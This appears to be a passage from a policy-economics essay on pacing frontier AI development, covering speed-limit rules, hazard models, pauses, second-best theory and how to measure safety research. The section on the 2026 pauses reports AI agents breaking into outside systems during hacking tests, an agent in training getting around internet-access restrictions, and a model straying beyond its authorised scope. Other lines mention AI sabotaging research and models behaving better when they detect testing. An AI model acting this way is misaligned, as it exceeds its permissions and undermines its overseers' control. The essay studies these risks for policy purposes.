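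The speed limit is also the only rule with this guarantee that is time-consistent, at least when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. A rule is time-consistent if the regulator never later finds another that would do at least as well whatever the company knows and wants, and better in some cases. This matters because a government can seldom bind its successors, and a company that expects the government to abandon a rule may behave differently from the start.

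The guarantee allows the regulator to know much less about the company than about the technology. To calculate the limit, the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is harmful and an idea of how evidence will change that probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that the regulator can observe the level and enforce the limit, that there is only one company, and that it interprets its evidence correctly, so the model doesn't cover an overconfident company. Their main model leaves out safety research, although they show that the result still holds if a harmful technology can become safe over time.

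### What the pacing proposals would limit

Pacing means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to do it:

- A temporary pause on making the most capable models better, while all of a company's compute, or computing power, serves customers.
- Minimum shares of compute for particular uses. The example is 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, which leaves 5 percent for building stronger models.
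- A lag on the models that companies use to automate AI research, so that they may only use models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. This slows research and postpones the point at which an AI could sabotage it.
- A cap on risk, which outside assessors would estimate for each company. The example is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month.

The AI Futures Project considers the first three imperfect substitutes for a direct limit on risk. It thinks the cap is probably the best system, although the cap needs more preparation. The cap is somewhat adaptive, since a company can go faster when the assessors' estimates fall. But the example figure of 1 percent a month is very permissive, because three companies that each stayed at that level would together create about a 30 percent chance of catastrophe in a year.

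Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI's report "Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development", Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. As Gan describes the essay, slower capability gains could allow a year or two more for safety research and testing.

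### Promising a limit on danger and a limit on delay

These proposals are meant to keep the danger low without delaying development so long that a rival catches up. Gan asks when a regulator can do both without knowing how productive safety research is.

In his model a company divides its compute between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The hazard rate, δ, is

δ = (h + k·Ḟ)·e^(−S)

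Here h is the state risk per month from AI models already in use, k is the transition risk per unit of capability gained, and Ḟ is the speed at which capability grows. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. The model covers the period from the first AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. That period lasts 18 months at full speed.

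Suppose the regulator sets a ceiling on the hazard and allows at most 12 months of delay. In Gan's scenario, the final model would create state risk of 2.82 a month if nobody had done any safety research, which would leave about a 6 percent chance of surviving one month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Safety knowledge therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires

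S ≥ ln(57), or about 4.05

With every computer working on safety, S grows by at most 0.236 a month, so the minimum time is 17 months, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months of only safety research would be too short, and no rule could satisfy both promises.

Gan also looks for a rule that works. The company first spends a year using all its compute for safety research. The industry's compute doubles every six months in the scenario, so the company has four times as much by the end of the year. It can then follow its original development path exactly a year late with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of the original 50 percent, and use the rest for more safety research.

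This learn-first rule keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that minimum, the productivity bound, the chance of catastrophe under the rule is 8 percent. Gan compares this with 75 percent at full speed, but that figure uses the full assumed productivity. Full speed is riskier when research is less productive, with a 93.5 percent chance of catastrophe at half the assumed productivity, so the comparison understates how much the rule reduces the risk.

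Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The main difficulty is that they receive nothing for the first 30 months. The loss looks small only because services become much more valuable afterwards. It is hard to imagine a company turning away every customer for that long, or investors paying for its computers in the meantime.

Better evidence would greatly reduce the loss of services that the promise requires. If the regulator could be sure that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning would be enough, and customers would get about 39 percent of the company's compute during development. They would lose about 4 percent of five-year services, but still about half of the services in the first two years. In a version where development at full speed takes 36 months, the stricter rule reduces five-year services by 43 percent instead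 of 13 percent.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75 percent risk and the 18 months are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not measurements, and Gan presents his results as consequences of them.

He derives the productivity of safety research from another judgment in the example, that a system of risk caps would lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. He interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which compute doesn't grow and safety research continues at its usual rate. To produce this reduction, each month of research has to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Twelve such months leave about 36 percent of it, which lowers the cumulative hazard from 1.39 to 0.49. Waiting adds 0.02, for a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

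The result depends on the AI Futures Project's guess about how much risk would remain under risk caps. If that guess had been 60 percent, the same method would have estimated safety research to be less than half as productive, and no rule could have satisfied both guarantees at the same ceiling.

The starting risk is equally uncertain. Gan cites a forecasting group that puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. In his calculations, a lower starting risk doesn't make the promises easier to keep, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stays the same and the full-speed risk is 10 percent, the minimum time for safety research falls from about 17 months to about 6.

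### A pause with safety research and a pause without it

Gan compares six rules. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under each when safety research is as productive as he assumes, and when it is a quarter as productive. He adjusts the hazard so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. Five of the rules delay development by up to a year, and the sixth, a minimum safety share paid for by customers, causes no delay.

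| Rule | Assumed productivity | A quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 16 percent | 60 percent |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 20 percent | 54 percent |
| Minimum safety share, paid for by customers | 46 percent | 68 percent |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 63 percent | 69 percent |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 65 percent | over 99 percent |
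| Lag on models used for research | 68 percent | 87 percent |

A pause lowers the risk by 55 points if the company moves its research compute to safety, and by 12 points if it gives all its compute to customers. Most of the difference comes from how much the company learns about safety. When it moves its research compute to safety, it learns at 2.2 times the usual rate. When it gives all its compute to customers, it still learns from watching its models in use, but at half the usual rate. In the model, the company finishes development with the equivalent of about 38 ordinary months of safety learning in the first case and about 20 in the second, compared with 18 at full speed.

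The second kind of pause can help even if safety research achieves nothing, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company then moves faster through the most dangerous stages. A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly 5 points, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. This result assumes that transition risk rises only in proportion to speed, as in the ζ = 1 case of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If the risk rises faster than that, a rush to use idle computers could make the pause harmful. Critics of pauses call this problem a compute overhang.

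The ceiling does surprisingly badly, even though it limits danger more directly than the other rules. The company doesn't reach the ceiling until month 13, and it learns no more than usual before then. It then spends about 17 months at the highest permitted hazard, which adds 0.83 to cumulative risk. The learn-first rule keeps the hazard within the same ceiling and, at the same productivity, leaves a risk of only 2 percent. A regulator that set a monthly limit and let the company decide how to meet it could get either result.

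### Should a pause come early or late?

In Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is immediately, because knowledge gained early makes every later model safer and the first models are the safest to have during a pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, usually recommends instead moving quickly to artificial general intelligence, then pausing for a few months or years before deploying it widely.

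His reason is that safety researchers will learn most when they can study the actual system. He assumes very rapid progress for the first weeks or months after it exists, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. Gan tests a milder version of this idea. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of development and half of the early knowledge goes out of date, the best month to start a pause moves from the first to the tenth. Waiting until then reduces risk by 48 points instead of 45, so an early pause is only slightly worse even under assumptions that favour a late one.

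Bostrom also lets the pause depend on safety tests. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Such tests are good at exposing very dangerous systems, since one with an 80 percent risk has less than a 1 percent chance of passing three in a row. But a system with a 10 percent risk passes three tests 73 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent risk does so 51 percent of the time, so passing does little to distinguish the two. The tests still raise expected welfare, because decision-makers launch sooner after good results and later after bad ones.

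The length of his pauses depends heavily on whose lives count. He considers only people who are alive today, and assumes that superintelligence could extend their remaining lives from about 40 years to 1,400. On that basis, launching it immediately is better than never launching it at any risk of extinction up to 97 percent. When waiting makes the launch safer, a simplified version of his calculation says that another year's delay is worthwhile if

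w·P/(1 − P) > m

where P is the current risk of the launch, w is the share of it that a year of safety work removes, and m is the yearly chance of dying from something else. Suppose w is 10 percent. A life expectancy of 40 years gives an m of 2.5 percent, and people should launch once the risk falls to 20 percent.

That value of m is too high for a short delay, because it implies 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of the population. At that rate, people should wait until the risk falls to about 7 percent. For someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival, m is the background risk of extinction. If that is 0.1 percent a year, as in the growth simulation, the launch should wait until its risk falls to about 1 percent.

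The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't imply particular policies, and he leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Much of this dispute would remain even if someone measured the danger exactly, because the three answers of 20, 7 and 1 percent come from the same formula and the same rate of safety progress.

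### Who should give up the compute?

Compute for more safety research has to come from customers or from capability research. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares how much risk each option removes for a given loss of services.

Taking compute for safety research from customers keeps new models on schedule, but people get fewer or slower answers in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new model, but customers wait longer for better models and for the compute that research will release when development is finished. The better source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers can use. In the main scenario, the compute for safety research should come from customers alone if they will get more than 63.5 percent of all compute at the end, and from capability research as well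 if they will get less.

A rule that takes compute only from customers, and takes most of it early, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose about two months' worth of services over the 18-month period. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the same rule lowers it to 14 percent. The best rule Gan tested that also slows research lowers the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

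That result weakens the link between safety and delay. A country that fears losing its lead could still require more safety research, as long as companies respond by serving fewer customers rather than slowing development. But this requirement leaves far more risk than a well-used pause does in the first model. It also depends on someone being able to tell safety research from capability research, and the two often overlap.

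### The pauses and the accord of 2026

Companies slowed down in 2026, mostly in response to accidents. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. "Path to Astra" (2026) explains that OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests. According to its August post "Improving our alignment and security efforts", Anthropic halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

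OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. The company said it was pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

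These pauses are examples of learning by use. The incidents revealed dangers that the companies had missed, and the damage was small enough to survive. OpenAI said that it would resume training when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the length of the pause depends on new evidence, as it would under an adaptive limit. But the company itself makes that judgment, and it has more to gain from resuming than the public does. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit addresses this conflict of interest.

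On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on "superintelligence". The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Such auditors might become the assessors that a risk cap requires, but the accord is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Trump had promised a few days earlier never to "stifle" AI, so a mandatory speed limit seemed unlikely in the near term.

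### Rivals, lost benefits and continuing danger

A pause may simply let someone else develop the technology first. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats that year as a fixed deadline and does not model the rival's choices.

The danger of losing the lead depends on how careful the rival is. Suppose the leader would create a 10 percent risk at full speed and a 3 percent risk after a pause, while a less careful rival would create a 30 percent risk. If the leader is certain to stay ahead without a pause, pausing lowers the total risk only if the rival's chance of overtaking is then below about 26 percent. A leader that can't estimate that chance doesn't know whether pausing would reduce the risk.

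Delay also postpones any benefits of AI. The Institute for Progress mentions economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and cures for diseases, and thinks a decision to slow down should not be taken lightly. It would therefore make any slowdown conditional. Regulators would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are dangerous, and companies that crossed the threshold would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere, for example to serving users and developing new applications.

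Even very large lost benefits do not by themselves settle whether to delay frontier AI. Suppose superintelligence would immediately end all ordinary deaths, so that a year's delay would mean 62 million more deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Few would expect AI to end death so quickly, and a more realistic estimate of the deaths it would prevent would lower the break-even point. But a pause without useful safety research might not reduce the risk by even that much.

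Bostrom lists other ways a pause can go wrong. It might come too early and use up public patience, or exempt the military and push development into secret programmes. Badly designed rules could slow useful applications and have companies follow procedures that don't reduce the real danger.

Early in Gan's scenario, the state risk that continues during a pause hardly matters, because a month-long pause adds only about 0.2 percent to the risk. Just before the final model is complete, a month-long pause would carry roughly a 45 percent chance of catastrophe. Even a pause that moves all research compute to safety does more harm than good if it starts in the last few weeks. By then, a pause would make people safer only if the company also took its existing models out of use.

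## How distortions combine, and why their size has to be measured

Governments usually face more than one distortion. A country may do too little to protect itself against engineered viruses, require too much paperwork for harmless research, and take decades to revise either policy. Fixing whichever problem is easiest can leave people in more danger than before.

### The theory of the second best

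Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general version of this point in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). If one of the conditions for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. The second best is the best policy available when at least one distortion cannot be removed.

Lancaster illustrated the theorem with a three-sector economy (Gradoz, 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*). In his example, bakers sell bread in a competitive market, a monopoly that nobody can control overcharges for gas, and the government sets the price of electricity. If gas were fairly priced, the price of electricity should equal the cost of producing one more unit. But when gas is overpriced, electricity at that price attracts too many of the customers whom gas could serve with fewer resources. The best price for electricity is then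 generally higher than the cost of producing one more unit.

*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* points out that the theorem's mathematics doesn't depend on its economic interpretation. The theorem can therefore also apply to the chance of survival. In the earlier example, useless paperwork slows the growth of technology from 2 to 1.8 percent a year. If safety policy follows wealth, abolishing the paperwork raises the chance of survival by about three percentage points.

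Suppose instead that safety improves on a fixed timetable, which the government wrote for growth of 2 percent. With the paperwork in place, technology advances more slowly than the timetable allows for, and the chance of survival is about 73 percent, by the rough arithmetic used earlier for lax regulation. Abolishing the paperwork lowers that chance to 62 percent.

The paperwork helps only because nobody corrects the fixed timetable. It is also expensive, since after a century society could consume 18 percent less than it otherwise would. A government that can revise the timetable should do so and abolish the paperwork.

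### When a bad rule is worth keeping

The society in the earlier example values its future at 50 times one year's consumption and faces a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. A blunt rule for all biology laboratories removes 30 percent of the hazard, as would a licence required only for dangerous work. The table gives the yearly value of each policy as a share of consumption.

| Policy | Value of the protection | Cost | Net benefit |
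|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blunt rule | 1.5 percent | 1 percent | 0.5 percent |
| Licence for dangerous work | 1.5 percent | 0.1 percent | 1.4 percent |

The blunt rule wastes 0.9 percent of consumption every year, but repealing it makes the society worse off unless the licence follows. If legislators have only one chance to act, repeal is worthwhile when the licence has more than a 36 percent chance (0.5/1.4) of following. If the rule cost 1.4 percent of consumption, a 7 percent chance would be enough. If it cost more than 1.5 percent, the society should repeal it even if nothing replaced it.

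Legislators can avoid the gamble by introducing the licence and repealing the blunt rule in the same law.

### Do crude rules crowd out better ones?

The opposing view is that a crude rule often prevents better ones from being adopted. Politicians can claim to have dealt with the problem, and companies that have paid to comply may defend the rule because it keeps out competitors. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler's argument that regulation often serves the interests of the companies it regulates rather than the public's.

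If this is right, repealing the blunt rule can be better even if it leaves a long gap before the licence is introduced. Suppose the licence would take 40 years to introduce if the blunt rule stayed in force. Over that time, the rule would bring a net benefit of 40 × 0.5 percent, or 20 percent of a year's consumption. Without discounting, repeal is better if the licence is then introduced within about 26 years.

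The most direct evidence comes from climate policy. *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, 2019) reports six experiments on whether a mild measure makes people less willing to support a strong one. The mild measure was to sign households up for green electricity unless they opted out. People given the option of supporting this were less likely to support a carbon tax, but the effect could disappear when they learned how little the mild measure would achieve. The experiments measured opinions, so they don't show that crude laws prevent better ones.

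The historical evidence is mixed. The weak American chemicals law of 1976 lasted 40 years before Congress rewrote it. American drug regulation also began with a weak law, passed in 1906 and mostly about purity and labels, but Congress required evidence of safety in 1938 and of effectiveness in 1962. Nobody can observe what Congress would have done without the earlier laws.

A weak rule can also do harm without crowding out a better one. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose AI system that one company builds and specialists adapt for particular uses. In the model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe. This might happen, for example, if the company left safety work to the specialists and they did no more than the law required. The result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real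 rules backfire.

### Reform without knowing the right direction

Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, rejects the interpretation that the theory of the second best rules out any reform until somebody has worked out how all the distortions interact. He and Lancaster meant only to warn against applying ideal rules one at a time, and he agrees that governments should tax heavy polluters without knowing every side effect.

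Lipsey disagrees with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng about what a government should do when it can't tell whether a rule should be stricter or more lenient. Ng argues in *Towards a Theory of Third‐Best* that it should use the rule that would be right in an ideal economy. Lipsey replies that this works only if that rule is already in place. Otherwise, he says, the government should leave things as they are, because a change made without knowing the right direction does harm on average.

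Suppose the loss from a badly set rule is the square of its distance from the best setting, and the rule is now two units away. A one-unit step in the right direction reduces the loss by 3, from 4 to 1. A one-unit step in the wrong direction increases it by 5, from 4 to 9. If both directions are equally likely to be right, the step increases the loss by 1 on average, whereas a government that knew the right direction would reduce it by 3.

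Lipsey's advice is harder to follow when technology is changing. If the hazard grows with technology, keeping the same rule leaves people in more danger each year.

Second-best theory can help with the choice between speed and safety, because that choice depends heavily on a few quantities and it is possible to work out which evidence would change the decision. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, an article in the *Cato Journal*, dismisses the theory as a blackboard exercise that can't help with public issues, which is a reasonable complaint about an economy with thousands of interacting distortions.

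### How sure does a supporter of speed have to be?

The following calculation is new arithmetic based on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation and is not a result from their paper. A ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of survival by about 0.72 percentage points if policy follows wealth, and lowers it by about 5.9 points if safety follows the calendar. If p is the probability that policy follows wealth, the leap raises expected survival only when

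0.72·p > 5.9·(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 89 percent.

For a short leap, the threshold is roughly

p > g·X/(g·X + δ)

where g is the growth rate of technology, X is cumulative risk and δ is today's hazard rate. Each year of the leap removes δ of risk if policy follows wealth and adds g·X if safety doesn't respond. The threshold is high because nearly all the risk in the simulation lies in the future.

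The next table shows how the threshold changes with the assumptions. It uses the rough method, which gives the same threshold as the full simulation, 89 percent, but slightly different changes in survival.

| What happens if policy does not follow wealth promptly | Change in survival in that case | Change if policy follows promptly | Threshold for p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety doesn't respond at all | −6.2 points | +0.7 points | 89 percent |
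| No response, but the hazard is already at its peak | −6.0 points | +1.1 points | 84 percent |
| No response, but the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 | −3.7 points | +1.0 points | 79 percent |
| Safety measures arrive five years early instead of ten | −2.7 points | +0.7 points | 78 percent |
| Policy responds fully after 60 years, and the hazard is already at its peak | −0.5 points | +1.1 points | 29 percent |

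If the lag is shorter than about 40 years, the leap helps in both cases, so there is no threshold. If all risk comes from developing new technology, and each step carries the same risk at any speed, a leap before mitigation begins does not improve the chance of survival even when policy follows wealth, so no probability would be high enough. All these thresholds are based only on survival. The leap also makes society about 22 percent richer, and people who value that should accept a lower probability.

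Suppose a government thinks safety policy is equally likely to depend on wealth or on calendar time. The leap would lower expected survival by 2.6 points, so the government should refuse it. If it could first find out which is true, it would accept the leap only if policy depends on wealth, and expected survival would rise by 0.36 points.

A study that is right 80 percent of the time would be useless for this decision. A favourable result would raise the probability from 50 to 80 percent, which is still below the threshold, so the government would refuse the leap whatever the study found. A study that is right 99 percent of the time would raise expected survival by 0.33 points, nearly as much as one that is always right.

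Research could be worth much more if technology is going to leap ahead anyway, because discovering that safety depends on calendar time would give the government a reason to revise its timetable. If the government revised it fully and immediately, the leap would produce a gain of 0.7 points instead of a loss of 5.9.

### Studying a catastrophe that has never happened

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect that plausible models in which their result fails would raise questions that only evidence can answer, but they don't propose particular studies.

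Any such study has no record of existential catastrophes to learn from. People who examine human history will find no extinction in it, whether the hazard was 0.01 percent or 1 percent a year, because an extinction would have left nobody to look. Researchers therefore have to study smaller harms or ask experts, and then judge how far the findings apply to extinction.

### Measuring the lag between wealth and safety

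Researchers could measure how closely safety follows wealth by comparing when countries adopted the same rule, such as a ban on leaded petrol. Suppose one country reached a certain income ten years before another. If safety follows wealth, that country should also have adopted the ban about ten years earlier. But if safety improves over time regardless of wealth, both countries should have adopted it at about the same time.

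With enough countries and rules, researchers could estimate how much earlier a rule arrives for each ten-year lead in income. An estimate of eight years, with a margin of error of two, would not settle the question, because the simulation requires at least nine years, which is within that margin.

This comparison could understate the link with wealth. If rich countries adopt a rule because they are rich and poorer ones quickly copy it, the adoption dates will be close together even though wealth started the process. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking whether countries tightened their rules after sudden windfalls, such as a rise in the price of the oil they export.

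Researchers could also compare industries. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes growth models by Jones and Aschenbrenner in which inventors choose between ordinary and safety technology, and research shifts towards safety as society gets richer. Patent records could show whether the share of inventions meant to improve safety rises more in industries whose customers have become richer.

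A long lag would be difficult to detect with any of these methods, because 50 years of data provide little evidence about a lag of 45 years. The larger problem is that voters have direct experience of pollution and road accidents, so even a precise estimate of how quickly they demand protection from those harms might be wrong for engineered pandemics.

### Measuring what a rule removes and what it costs

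The break-even test requires estimates of the share of the hazard that a rule removes and the share of progress that it prevents. Researchers could estimate both from a sudden rule change, such as the 2014 pause on virus research, by counting accidents and publications before and after it, in the affected field and in a similar one that the rule didn't cover.

Accidents have to be fairly common for this to work. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall, researchers would need a period with about 150 accidents before the change and an equally long period after it. Even then, a rule that prevents 30 percent of minor laboratory infections might prevent a very different share of pandemics, and it might do nothing about deliberate attacks.

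A rule can slow progress by too little to show up in economic statistics. If a field produces 1 percent of general progress and a rule halves its work, general progress falls by 0.5 percent. At 2 percent growth, this lowers the growth rate by only 0.01 percentage points. Researchers would have to estimate the loss by studying the field itself, for example by tracing how often other scientists and inventors use its results. They would also have to check whether the work stopped or moved abroad.

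Experts could estimate the yearly risk of a catastrophe with and without a rule. The same experts could also forecast outcomes that will soon be known, such as the number of laboratory infections reported next year, and the risk estimates of those who forecast well could get more weight. But skill at predicting common events may not carry over to events that have never happened.

### Measuring how safety research turns time into protection

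Gan estimates that safety research at its usual pace halves the hazard about every eight months. His learn-first rule works as promised only if the halving takes no more than about a year. An experiment would therefore have to distinguish halving in eight months from halving in, say, 16.

An experiment could give several teams the same AI model with known faults and randomly assign each team a different amount of time to fix them. Independent testers who don't know how long each team had would then try to make the repaired models misbehave. If the share of successful attempts fell steadily with time, the rate of decline would give a first estimate of what a pause could achieve. Varying the number of researchers and computers separately would also show whether more money can make up for less time. If it can, a government could get the same protection by paying for more research instead of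 delaying development.

The main weakness of the estimate is that testers find only the faults they think to look for. A model may also behave better in a test than in use if it detects that it is being tested. Halving the failures in a test may not halve the chance of a catastrophe. The estimate could quickly become outdated, because better AI tools may speed up safety research and more capable models may be harder to make safe.
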